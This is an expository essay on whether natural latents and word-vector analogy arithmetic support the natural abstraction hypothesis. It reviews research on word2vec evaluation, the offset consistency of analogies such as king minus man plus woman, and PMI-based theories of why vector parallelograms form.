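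The same two researchers admit this gap in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, where they test the theory on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. They ran one clustering program twice from different starting points and compared the cluster labels. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The theoretical limits were 0.37 and 0.44 bits, depending on the direction, but these ignored the differences between the two runs' predictions. The result is encouraging, but the case was very easy because both runs used the same program and the same flowers.

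Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that whether information is redundant depends on the choice of observables. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of a line, either both on the left or both on the right. If you describe the particles by their positions, they share information, because you can tell from either position which side the other particle is on. If you describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears, although the particles haven't changed and physicists use both descriptions.

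Wentworth replied that the world comes with a strongly preferred way to divide it up, because things mostly affect what is near them in space and time. How a learner represents each local patch makes no difference to the theory, as long as the representation doesn't mix distant patches. The reviewers remained sceptical, since the centre of mass does mix distant particles and is still sensible to track. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the division, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

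I think Wentworth's answer is decent for physical objects, but it's less clear how it applies to text. You could divide a book into words, sentences or chapters, and the choice affects which latents are natural, just as a single coin flip gives far less information about the coin's bias than a batch of 1,000 flips.

### Word meanings and condensation

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* is mainly an attempt to explain how words can mean the same thing to different people. When Alice and Bob hear that a fox jumped, each updates part of their own model of the world, and communication works only if those parts correspond.

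The proposal is that words point to clusters of similar things, and that the cluster label is a natural latent over a thing's features. The features should be independent within a cluster, and you should be able to identify the cluster even if you ignore any one of them. A child can then find the clusters without any labels and needs only about one example to attach each word to its cluster.

The authors admit that a cluster label is far too simple for most everyday words. The model also assumes that both people use the same features, which leaves open how they come to agree on those features. Wentworth hopes that this agreement ultimately rests on a shared sense of what is near what in space and time. But natural latents don't single out one theory of meaning. According to *Interoperable High Level Structures*, the pair's two main attempts, both centred on nouns and built on natural latents,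 produced totally different models.

Ordinary concepts are also a problem for the redundancy condition. One reader pointed out to Wentworth that you can't tell a dog from a cat by looking at a single atom, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms. Wentworth agreed that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. A weaker version, which requires only that you can recover the latent after dropping any one part, is too lax, because you can lose far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He described finding a condition between the two as an active topic.

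A newer theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, deals with many latents at once. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains that a model can have a different latent for each group of observables. To score the model on a group, you add up the information in every latent that affects any member of the group. The total can't be lower than the group's entropy, and the closer it is to that entropy, the better. A good model has to score well on every group at the same time.

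The summary illustrates this with 36 points from four clusters, which form two pairs. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on some groups of points and badly on most others. A neural network that turns one random vector into all 36 points does badly on most groups, especially small ones. A model with separate variables for the cluster centres, the centres of the pairs and the clusters' common shape does much better on most groups. *Condensation and Relevance* describes ordinary compression as mashing all the information together, and condensation as sorting it into droplets so that you can answer a typical question by looking at a few of them. This sorting would be a reason to expect concepts to be discrete, as the hypothesis claims.

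If two models both score perfectly, you can recover each latent in one, together with the broader latents above it, from the corresponding group of latents in the other. The agreement between natural latents is the special case with only one latent. *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's theory, also stresses how closely the theory's aims and methods resemble Wentworth's. The theory has some of the same limitations. A perfect score again requires redundancy, because any single observation a latent affects must be enough to reveal that latent. The agreement theorem still concerns which information determines which, regardless of how hard the conversion is to compute.

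### Is a person's gender a natural latent?

The arithmetic that leads from king to queen depends on gender, so it matters whether gender meets the conditions. None of the works above applies them to passages about a person. The analysis below is original and unpublished.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two passages about the same person from an English biography, and let the latent be the person's gender, simplified to two equally likely values. Redundancy mostly holds, because a single "she" or "his" usually reveals the gender. If each passage leaves a reader 99% sure, the redundancy error is about 0.08 bits out of 1. The error would be much larger for passages without pronouns, or for a language such as Finnish, which has no gendered pronouns.

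Gender fails the mediation condition badly. Suppose you know that the person in both passages is a woman, and then you read in one of them that she studied radium in Paris. You would be much more confident that the other mentions a Nobel Prize. The passages have a career, a century and a set of relatives in common, and gender explains very little of that. A larger latent, such as the person's identity, mediates much better, but it isn't redundant, because you can't identify the person from many passages. There may be no good natural latent over the two passages.

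Condensation doesn't guarantee gender a variable of its own either, because it merges latents that affect exactly the same observables. Gender stays separate from attributes such as the person's career and century only if it affects a different set of passages than they do.

The main theorem still applies because it only requires gender to be redundant. Any latent that fully explains the connection between the two passages must determine gender to within 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits. So if a language model has such a latent, that latent must contain the information about gender in some form.

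That prediction is fairly easy to satisfy. A language model can have the first passage available while it predicts the second, so it could be like the Bob who keeps X₁ and never extracts anything from it. The theorem also doesn't require gender to have its own direction in the network, or the offset from man to woman to match the one from king to queen. Those are questions about encoding, which only experiments on real models can answer.

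## How well does word-vector arithmetic solve analogies?

The sum that leads from king to queen is the best-known evidence that a program can encode a relation such as gender as a direction. The idea is older than word vectors. In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram. In their model, concepts are points in a space, with similar concepts close together. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", people find the step that leads from a to b, take the same step from c, and choose the concept nearest to where they land.

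In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues tested this parallelogram rule on vectors from a neural network trained to predict words in broadcast news. They hadn't trained the network on analogies. They wrote 8,000 questions about English grammar, such as "work is to worked as accept is to what?", and their best vectors answered almost 40% correctly. Random guessing would get far less than 1%. Even in this first test, accuracy varied by part of speech. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reprints the original table, which gives 62% for verbs, 29% for nouns and 24% for adjectives.

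### How word2vec learns its vectors

Word2vec, a program that a team at Google released the same year, made the arithmetic famous. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, attributes its popularity to simplicity, since anyone could download it and discover that man is to woman as king is to queen.

Word2vec has two versions, both of which learn by predicting which words occur together. In an example from *The Corpus Replication Task* (2018), CBOW (continuous bag of words) predicts "apple" from its neighbours "a", "fruit", "is" and "an", while skip-gram predicts the neighbours from "apple".

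Researchers usually train skip-gram with a shortcut called negative sampling, which did best on analogies among the training methods compared in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). The training works like this:

1. Give every word two vectors of random numbers: v, for when it is the current word, and u, for when it is a neighbour.
2. Go through the text one word at a time, pairing the current word with each word in a small window around it, such as five words on either side.
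3. For each real pair, make a few false ones by pairing the current word with words picked at random.
4. Estimate the probability that a pair is real as σ(v · u), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the vectors slightly, so that the estimate rises for the real pair and falls for the false ones.

In symbols, each adjustment increases

log σ(v · u_real) + Σ log σ(−v · u_false)

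where the sum runs over the false neighbours. At the end, people generally keep v as the word's vector and discard u.

Two words that often appear near the same words get similar vectors, because their vectors must have large dot products with those of the same neighbours. "Man" and "woman" both often appear near "sit", "sleep" and "drink", so their vectors are fairly close together.

That explains why similar words cluster, but it doesn't obviously explain parallelograms. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, makes this objection with nationalities. Suppose the program has put Frenchman, Spaniard and Dane in one cluster, and French, Spanish and Danish in another. Swapping the vectors for Frenchman and Dane leaves the average similarity within each cluster unchanged, but "French is to Frenchman as Danish is to Dane" no longer works. Some theories explain why parallelograms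 arise anyway, but they matter only if word vectors actually form parallelograms.

### From king to queen, step by step

The usual scoring rule for "a is to b as c is to what?" is:

answer = the word x, other than a, b and c, with the highest cos(x, b − a + c)

For "man is to woman as king is to what?", a is man, b is woman and c is king. Church tested this question on vectors that Google had trained on news articles. The vocabulary had about 300,000 words, each represented by 300 numbers. The program computes woman − man + king and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding man, woman and king.

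"Queen" came first with 0.71, followed by "monarch" (0.62), "princess" (0.59), "crown prince" (0.55) and "prince" (0.54). The rest of the top ten included "kings", "sultan" and "monarchy". Church counts only two singular feminine words among the ten, but he marks "Queen Consort" as masculine, presumably by mistake.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that you can do the same calculation without adding or subtracting any word vectors. If every word vector has length 1, which is how most people run the test, then

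cos(x, b − a + c) = [cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)] / |b − a + c|

The divisor is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one scores highest. The program finds a word that is similar to woman and to king but not to man.

In Church's table, queen has a similarity of 0.32 to woman, 0.17 to man and 0.65 to king, so its total is 0.32 − 0.17 + 0.65 = 0.80. Monarch's similarities are 0.25, 0.19 and 0.64, so its total is 0.70. Dividing these totals by about 1.13 gives the scores of 0.71 and 0.62. Queen and monarch are almost equally similar to king, so queen's lead comes almost entirely from its similarities to woman and man. The word "kings" is even closer to king, at 0.71, but its similarity to woman is only 0.06.

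A sum has the weakness that one large term can swamp the others. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", for which their vectors gave Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq resembles England slightly more than Mosul does (0.153 against 0.130), because both are countries. But Mosul resembles Baghdad much more than Iraq does (0.755 against 0.631), and that decides the sum. They proposed multiplying and dividing the similarities instead:

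score(x) = cos(x, b) × cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

Iraq now scores higher than Mosul, 0.736 to 0.691. But the example makes the method look a little better than it is. For word2vec vectors, Levy and Goldberg say they first rescale each cosine to lie between 0 and 1, to avoid negative numbers. With that rescaling, Mosul again scores higher, 0.87 to 0.83.

The multiplicative rule still did better overall. On the standard Google test set, it raised word2vec's accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7%. It helped much more with vectors that Levy and Goldberg built without a neural network, in which each number records how strongly a word is associated with one neighbouring word. Accuracy for those rose from 45.1% to 68.2%. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the network preserves patterns already in the word counts rather than discovering new ones.

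### Which relations work?

The Google test set comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), in which a skip-gram model with 300 numbers per word got 53.3% of the questions right. It contains 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Church's 2016 results, for the vectors that Google released, show how much the categories differ:

| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
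| Comparatives | young : younger | 91% |
| Nationalities | Ukraine : Ukrainian | 90% |
| Plurals | snake : snakes | 90% |
| Superlatives | young : youngest | 87% |
| Family (male and female) | uncle : aunt | 85% |
| Capitals of well-known countries | Tokyo : Japan | 83% |
| Capitals of the world | Zagreb : Croatia | 79% |
| Present participles | write : writing | 78% |
| US cities and states | Worcester : Massachusetts | 71% |
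| Verbs in the third person | write : writes | 68% |
| Past tense | walking : walked | 66% |
| Opposites | sure : unsure | 43% |
| Currencies | Vietnam : dong | 35% |
| Adverbs | usual : usually | 29% |

The set is narrow for its size because its questions combine a small number of word pairs in every possible way. More than half of the questions about facts and meaning concern capitals. Every word in the set also appears in at least two positions, and Church used this to build a deliberate cheat that scored 98.7%. He then rewrote 190 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, so that word2vec had to find the last word itself, and it got 1% right.

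Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS. It has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, ten of each of four types:

- inflections, such as student : students
- word formation, such as able : unable
- dictionary relations, such as synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes
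- facts about the world, such as capitals, animal sounds and the colours of things

Vectors from GloVe, a program that learns from a table of how often words occur together, scored 80.4% on the Google set but 28.5% on BATS.

Gladkova and colleagues give their most detailed results for a weaker model, which they made by compressing a table of word counts. It averaged 22%. It scored 77% on capitals, 71% on regular plurals and 61% on comparatives, but only 16% on exact synonyms (sofa : couch), 10% on kinds of animal (cat : feline), 3% on parts and wholes (car : engine) and 0% on animals and their shelters (fox : den). These scores are low even though they accepted several answers to a question where possible. A typical mistake was to answer "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" with "potatoes".

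Accuracy on gender analogies was lower than their fame would suggest. The male and female pairs in BATS, such as actor : actress, scored 25%, far below word2vec's 85% on the family words in the Google set. The two figures come from different models, so the questions don't account for the whole gap. Levy and Goldberg's results also suggest that some failures come from a few words that turn up as wrong answers to many questions. Their word2vec vectors wrongly gave "Fresno" 82 times in the questions about cities and states.

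### What happens when the input words can be answers?

All of these scores depend on the program excluding the three words in the question as possible answers. This matters, even though a person wouldn't answer "king" either, because the arithmetic is supposed to show that the step from man to woman also leads from king to queen. If the step leads to a point that is still closer to king than to queen, the arithmetic hasn't shown that.

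Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained word2vec on web pages and Wikipedia and tested it on the Google analogy set without excluding the input words as answers. The nearest word was c, the starting word, in 93% of cases, and b in another 5%. In the toy example with invented two-number vectors, queen was nearer to the result than king was, but with real vectors the correct answer is rarely nearer than the starting word.

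Linzen also measured how much of the usual score you could get without the offset. One of his baselines ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c, so it answers the king question with the word closest to king. Another adds b to c without subtracting a. A third moves from c in the opposite direction, along a − b.

For plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was right 70% of the time, because the closest word to a singular noun is usually its plural, as with "banana" and "bananas". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. Across all categories, the full rule scored 60%, compared with roughly 31% without the subtraction and 24% for the nearest neighbour alone. The offset helps, but a good part of the full rule's score doesn't depend on it.

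How much the arithmetic helps also depends on how the vectors were trained. When Linzen trained word2vec on only two words on either side instead of five, the full rule's score fell to 53%, but the nearest-neighbour baseline fell to about 11%. Because the baseline was so low, these vectors gave the best evidence for consistent offsets, even though their full-rule score was the lowest.

Finally, he reversed the questions. If a fixed step leads from cities to states, the same step backwards should lead from states to cities. Accuracy on US cities fell from 69% to 17%. That may not be surprising, since a state has many cities, but accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each of those countries has only one capital.

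In 2018, Schluter found similar drops when she tested GloVe vectors of different sizes on the Google set. With 300 numbers per word, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 19.4% once she allowed the input words as answers. With 50 numbers it fell from 46.2% to 30.4%, so the 300-number vectors went from the most accurate size to the least accurate. She also warned against the familiar pictures of parallel lines between word pairs, because the lines joining two clusters of words tend to look parallel when the clusters are flattened onto a page, whether or not the words are paired correctly.

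The exclusion matters most when the right answer could be one of the input words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) helped popularize the use of analogies to expose stereotypes in word vectors, and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became a standard example. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual software could never have answered "doctor". When they removed the exclusion, the vectors gave "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", and "computer programmer" replaced "homemaker" in the analogy from the 2016 title.

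When Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, they got "man is to king as woman is to king". Accuracy on the Google set fell from 74% to 21% with the usual rule, and from 75% to 47% with Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative rule. Nissim and colleagues don't deny that word vectors contain social biases, and they cite better evidence for them.

Excluding the question's words from the possible answers can also lower the score. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the program can't return the correct answer, "white", because the question contains it.

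### Do the offsets point the same way?

Rogers and colleagues thought these failures happened because offsets are usually small, so adding one barely moves you away from the starting word. On BATS, they found the arithmetic works best when the right answer is already close to the starting word. They also found that offsets vary a lot within a relation. For example, they asked for the word that relates to "marry" as "reacquire" relates to "acquire", and repeated the question with nine other pairs of the same kind. The answers included "fiancée", "eloped", "marries" and "marrying". Only the pair "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer, "remarry".

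Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, disagreed about the size of the offsets, finding that an offset is typically about as long as the word vectors themselves. For example, the vectors for "king" and "queen" have a cosine of 0.65, so when both are scaled to length 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.65), or about 0.84, apart. According to Fournier and colleagues, the problem is that the offsets aren't parallel enough.

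You can work out how parallel they would have to be. Call the right answer d. With vectors of length 1, d beats the starting word c only if

(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d)

The squared length of d − c is 2(1 − cos(c, d)), so if the two offsets are equally long, the left side is 2(1 − cos(c, d)) times the cosine of the angle between them. Queen therefore beats king only if that cosine is more than one half, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Fournier and colleagues found that the average cosine in word2vec was about 0.30 for inflections and lower for everything else, so it's no surprise that the starting word usually wins.

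A cosine of 0.30 is still well above the average for offsets between randomly chosen words, which was zero. The arithmetic can fail to give the right word even when the offsets within a relation share a clear direction.

A shared direction isn't quite enough to establish a relation, however. Suppose countries are in one region of the space and capitals in another. Every line from a country to a capital will then point roughly the same way, including the line from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within each relation and checked whether the true offsets were more parallel than the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that two true offsets, picked at random, are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference. For word2vec on BATS, they found:

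| Type of relation | Correct, input words excluded | Correct, input words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | The same after shuffling | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 69% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Word formation | 16% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Facts | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Dictionary relations | 6% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Inflections pass this test easily. Facts pass only narrowly, because most of the agreement between their offsets remains when the pairs are shuffled so that, for example, France is matched with Beijing. The high scores for capitals may therefore partly reflect a general difference between countries and capitals, rather than the link between each country and its own capital. BATS includes gender in the facts group, but these results are averages over ten relations, so they don't show how well gender does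 by itself.

Levy and Goldberg had already found signs that direction carries information when something else narrows the choice. When they ranked candidates only by how closely the direction of x − c matched that of b − a, accuracy on the Google set fell to 14.5%, from 62.7% with the usual sum. They explained that many feminine words lie in the right direction from king without being royal. On another test, where the program only had to rank a given list of word pairs, direction alone scored 45%, against 38% for the usual sum.

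There may also be better ways to describe a relation than a single offset. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) used many example pairs instead of one. Their method trains a classifier on examples such as sister, wife and woman, then finds the word closest to king that it classifies as female. The method recovered relations that the offset had missed, and Rogers and colleagues found that it did just as well when they allowed the input words as answers. But it only works for relations between well-defined classes of words, so it can't help with synonyms.

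*Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) solved analogies by rotating vectors instead of shifting them, with almost the same accuracy. More general linear maps, which can stretch vectors as well as rotate them, were more accurate than either. Vectors can therefore encode a relation in a fairly simple way without encoding it as a single fixed shift.

### Results for later models

Fournier and colleagues ran the same tests on BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. They used each model's static vectors, which represent a word before the model takes the rest of the sentence into account. Pairing consistency for inflections was 0.82 in BERT and 0.65 in GPT-2. On word formation, with the input words allowed as answers, BERT scored 23% and GPT-2 scored 25%, compared with 0.5% for word2vec. But for dictionary relations, the consistency scores were 0.52 and 0.51, close to chance.

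Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues returned to the Google questions in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), using vectors they computed directly from Wikipedia word counts for a 10,000-word vocabulary. Accuracy rose as they kept more dimensions per vector, then levelled off, and it varied widely between categories. Their scoring rule, as printed, uses ordinary distance instead of cosine and doesn't exclude the input words. The results are good evidence that the parallelograms weren't a quirk of the original software. They don't test the embeddings inside current language models, and neither do the results for BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller.

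### Is the arithmetic an effect of scoring?

Word-vector arithmetic partly solves analogies. Without the rule against input words, king − man + woman gives "king", so the first step in the argument from king and queen fails as it stands. But the rule removes only three of about 300,000 words, and it can't explain why "queen" comes first among the rest, which depends on the vectors. Offsets within many relations are still more parallel than expected by chance, and this weaker claim is enough reason to ask where the regularity comes from.

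Word-vector arithmetic solves some analogies, which is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the pattern of successes is less encouraging. The most consistent offsets are for English inflections. A few of these, such as the difference between singular and plural, reflect something about the world, but the difference between "follow" and "follows" is just a rule of English. The arithmetic does worst on the relations between parts and wholes and between kinds and their members, which almost any learner would have to deal with. The vectors may still contain information about these relations in another form. But anyone who wants to use word vectors as evidence for natural abstractions has to explain why the most consistent offsets are mostly grammatical.

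## Why do word vectors form parallelograms?

Word2vec learns only to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs, and nothing in that task rewards parallelograms. Vectors computed directly from counts of how often words appear near each other also solve analogies, so the explanation has to start with those counts.

### From word counts to dot products

The basic quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

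PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

Suppose a text contains 10 million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "King" is the word in 5,000 of them, and "crown" is the neighbour in 2,000. If the two words occurred independently, you'd expect 5,000 × 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 1 pair of "king" with "crown". If there are actually 40, the ratio is 40 and the PMI is log 40, or about 3.69 (using natural logarithms, as throughout). A PMI of zero means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less often.

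In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg showed that skip-gram with negative sampling aims at these PMI values. Suppose the program makes five false pairs for every real one. It will then see "king" with "crown" 40 times in real pairs and about 5 times in false ones, so σ(v · u), its estimate of the probability that the pair is real, should be 40/45. σ(x) equals 40/45 when x is log(40/5) = log 8, or about 2.08, which is the PMI minus log 5. In general, with k false pairs for every real one, the best dot product is

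v · u = PMI(w, c) − log k

The values of PMI − log k can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Training word2vec produces short vectors whose dot products approximate the values in this table. This is called factorising a matrix. The fit can't be perfect, because the vectors have far fewer numbers than the table has columns. The table that Levy and Goldberg built from Wikipedia had 189,533 rows and as many columns, while their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers each. Word2vec fits frequent pairs best because errors on them count more in training. With five false pairs for every real one, the quantity that word2vec is trained to maximise was 39% away from its best possible value with 100 numbers per word, and 7% away with 1,000.

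### The ratio condition

Parallelograms follow from a simple condition on these counts. "Throne" appears about as often near "king" as near "queen", while "she" appears far more often near "queen". For "man" and "woman", "throne" is rare near both, but about equally rare, and "she" again strongly favours one of them. The condition is that the two comparisons agree for every word χ in the vocabulary:

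P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) = P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman)

For example, "she" might make up 0.2% of the neighbours of "king" and 2% of the neighbours of "queen", compared with 0.5% for "man" and 5% for "woman". Both ratios are one tenth, so the condition holds for "she". "King" and "man" can have quite different neighbours, as long as the ratios match.

The PMI of a word and χ is log P(χ | word) − log P(χ). If you take the logarithm of both sides of the condition, the terms in P(χ) cancel and leave

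PMI(king, χ) − PMI(queen, χ) = PMI(man, χ) − PMI(woman, χ)

This holds in every column of the table, so the row for king minus the row for queen equals the row for man minus the row for woman. The rows already form a parallelogram, in a space with one dimension for each word in the vocabulary. To get from the rows to the word vectors, replace each PMI with v · u + log k. The log k terms cancel as well, so for every χ

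(v_king − v_queen − v_man + v_woman) · u_χ = 0

The vector in brackets is at right angles to every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors span the space, only the zero vector has that property, so the vector in brackets is zero and king − man + woman equals queen.

This proof requires the ratios to match exactly and the dot products to reproduce the table exactly. Neither condition holds in practice. Attempts to explain the parallelograms differ mainly in what they assume to close these two gaps.

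### What the main theories assume

Arora and colleagues (2016) modelled text as a random walk through a space of meanings, in which nearby words tend to occur together. They assumed that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, and derived from this both the link between dot products and PMI and a limit on the error from ratios that don't quite match. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales pointed out a problem with the even spread in *What the Vec?* (2019). The probabilities of a word's possible neighbours always add up to 1, so a word that makes some neighbours more likely must make others less likely. No row of the PMI table can therefore be all positive or all negative, which means the rows can't be spread evenly in every direction. Arora and colleagues also assumed that a word's two vectors, v and u, are identical, which is incompatible with the PMI table of typical text.

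Gittens and colleagues (2017) instead based their proof on paraphrase, the idea that one word can stand in for several others together. According to *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019), this proof requires all words to be equally frequent, but real text has a few very common words and many rare ones. The proof also requires word2vec to learn the probability of a neighbour given a word, which it doesn't do when trained with negative sampling.

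Allen and Hospedales kept the idea of paraphrase but dropped these assumptions. They say "king" paraphrases "man" plus "royal" if the words found near "king" are roughly the words found where "man" and "royal" occur together. They prove that the row for "king" then equals the row for "man" plus the row for "royal", plus error terms. One of these measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the others measure how much "man" and "royal" depend on each other. The analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" holds when adding the same words to "man" and to "woman" gives "king" and "queen", with errors small enough to ignore.

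Their proof concerns the full rows of the table. To extend it to the short vectors, they assume that compressing the rows roughly preserves addition. Compression preserves addition exactly if you choose the word vectors by ordinary least squares (minimising the squared errors), but they don't prove the assumption for word2vec, whose compression isn't linear. They also drop log k, which they regard as an unhelpful side effect of the algorithm. This doesn't affect an analogy, because the log k terms cancel, but it does change a plain sum such as man + royal.

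In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) assume that the dot products reproduce the table with no error, but they avoid strong assumptions about how words are distributed. They derive exact conditions for a parallelogram, one of which is that PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) must be the same for king and queen as for man and woman. Allen and Hospedales objected that equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions, though the published theorem also requires the four vectors to lie in one plane. Wikipedia data give the theory some support, since the arithmetic tended to work better for relations in which PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) varied less from pair to pair (a correlation of −0.70).

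Each theory either makes a false assumption about language or idealises the step from counts to vectors. None of them explains why the ratios should match, how many dimensions the arithmetic needs, or why some analogies work with fewer dimensions than others.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues tried to answer these questions with a model of words. They borrowed from psychology the idea that a word can be described by a list of features, and represented each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female and plural, written as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects which words appear nearby, independently of the other attributes.

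In the simplest version, each attribute is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and has a strength s between 0 and 1. If two words agree on the attribute, this multiplies how often they occur together by 1 + s, and if they differ, it multiplies it by 1 − s. With d attributes, the full ratio is a product of d such factors:

P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) = (1 ± s₁) × (1 ± s₂) × … × (1 ± s_d)

The ratio condition follows. King and queen differ only in the attribute "female", so when you divide one's ratio by the other's, the factors for all the other attributes cancel. The remaining factor depends only on whether χ is a female word, and it's the same for man and woman.

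This arguably assumes most of what it is meant to explain, since assuming independent attributes is close to assuming the ratio condition itself. But the model also makes testable predictions about what the vectors should look like.

To turn a table into short vectors, you find the patterns that account for most of it. A pattern assigns one number to every word. It is an eigenvector of the table if multiplying the table by it gives back the same pattern, scaled by some factor. That factor is its eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the table, so you keep the K patterns with the largest ones. Each word's vector then has K coordinates, one per pattern, and each is the word's number in that pattern multiplied by the square root of the pattern's eigenvalue.

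The logarithm turns a product into a sum, so in this model PMI is a sum with one term for each attribute. In the simplest version, the eigenvectors of the PMI table are therefore the attributes, along with one that has the same value for every word. One eigenvector is positive for all royal words and negative for all others, another does the same for female words, and so on. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and nine eigenvectors describe their whole PMI table.

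Using the raw ratio instead of its logarithm also produces eigenvectors for *products* of attributes, such as royal times female, and these spoil the arithmetic.

### A worked example with four words

In an example with the words man, woman, king and queen, the attribute "royal" has a strength of 0.8 and "female" has a strength of 0.5. King and queen agree on "royal" and differ on "female", so their ratio is (1 + 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9. The ratio is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 for king and man, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for king and woman, and 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 for king with itself.

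For PMI, you need the logarithms of these factors. You can write each one as

log(1 ± s) = ½ log(1 − s²) ± ½ log[(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

The first part is the same whether the two words agree or differ, so it adds the same amount to every cell and doesn't affect offsets. The second part is ½ log 9 = 1.099 for "royal" and ½ log 3 = 0.549 for "female". A word's coordinates are the positive or negative square roots of these values, ±1.048 and ±0.741.

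You can check this against the table. The dot product of king and queen is 1.099 − 0.549, which is 0.549 when calculated from the unrounded values. The constant parts for the two attributes add up to −0.655, so the total is −0.105, which is log 0.9.

The raw ratio multiplies out differently. If a and a′ are the two words' values for "royal", and b and b′ are their values for "female", then

(1 + 0.8aa′)(1 + 0.5bb′) = 1 + 0.8aa′ + 0.5bb′ + 0.4(ab)(a′b′)

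The last term gives each word an extra coordinate of size √0.4 = 0.632. It is positive if the word's two attributes have the same sign, as they do for queen and man, and negative otherwise. Leaving out the constant coordinates, the vectors are:

| Word | From PMI | From the raw ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Man | (−1.048, −0.741) | (−0.894, −0.707, 0.632) |
| Woman | (−1.048, 0.741) | (−0.894, 0.707, −0.632) |
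| King | (1.048, −0.741) | (0.894, −0.707, −0.632) |
| Queen | (1.048, 0.741) | (0.894, 0.707, 0.632) |
| King − man + woman | (1.048, 0.741) | (0.894, 0.707, −1.897) |

With PMI, the sum is exactly the vector for queen. With the raw ratio, the first two coordinates match queen's but the third is far off. The result is 2.53 from queen and 1.90 from king, the nearest of the four words.

Dropping the third coordinate, which has the smallest eigenvalue, would fix the raw version here, but this stops working once there are many attributes of different strengths. The product of two strong attributes, say 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, outranks a single weak attribute with a strength of 0.3, so if you keep enough coordinates to include the weak attribute, you also include some products. PMI has no products to include, so the model's analogies stay exact however the strengths vary.

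### Tests on noisy tables and on Wikipedia

The model assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, but no language comes close to this. Korchinski and colleagues built a version with 12 attributes, which gives 4,096 words, and kept a random 15% of them. This removed more than 97% of the table, and they added random noise to the rest. The arithmetic still worked very well when they kept 12 or more dimensions. An attribute survives because its pattern extends across the whole vocabulary, so its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, while the eigenvalues of random noise grow only with the square root of that number. Keeping far too many dimensions eventually spoils the result, because the extra ones contain mostly noise.

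On real word counts from Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithm of the ratio did better than vectors built from the raw ratio, as the model predicts. The eigenvalues also varied widely, as you'd expect if attributes have very different strengths. They would all have been about the same size under the even spread that Arora and colleagues assumed.

The most informative test examined whether word2vec learns the relation between king and queen from phrases like "the king and queen". For each relation, Korchinski and colleagues set to zero the entries for words that form a pair, such as a country and its capital, and accuracy barely fell. They cite an earlier experiment by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in which analogies still worked after the sentences containing such pairs were removed from the training text.

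The attribute model explains why. Each word has only one partner for a given attribute, so with 256 words the deletion affects 256 of the table's 65,536 entries, or 0.4%. The offset from king to queen depends on the entries that relate each of them to all the other words, and the deletion leaves those in place.

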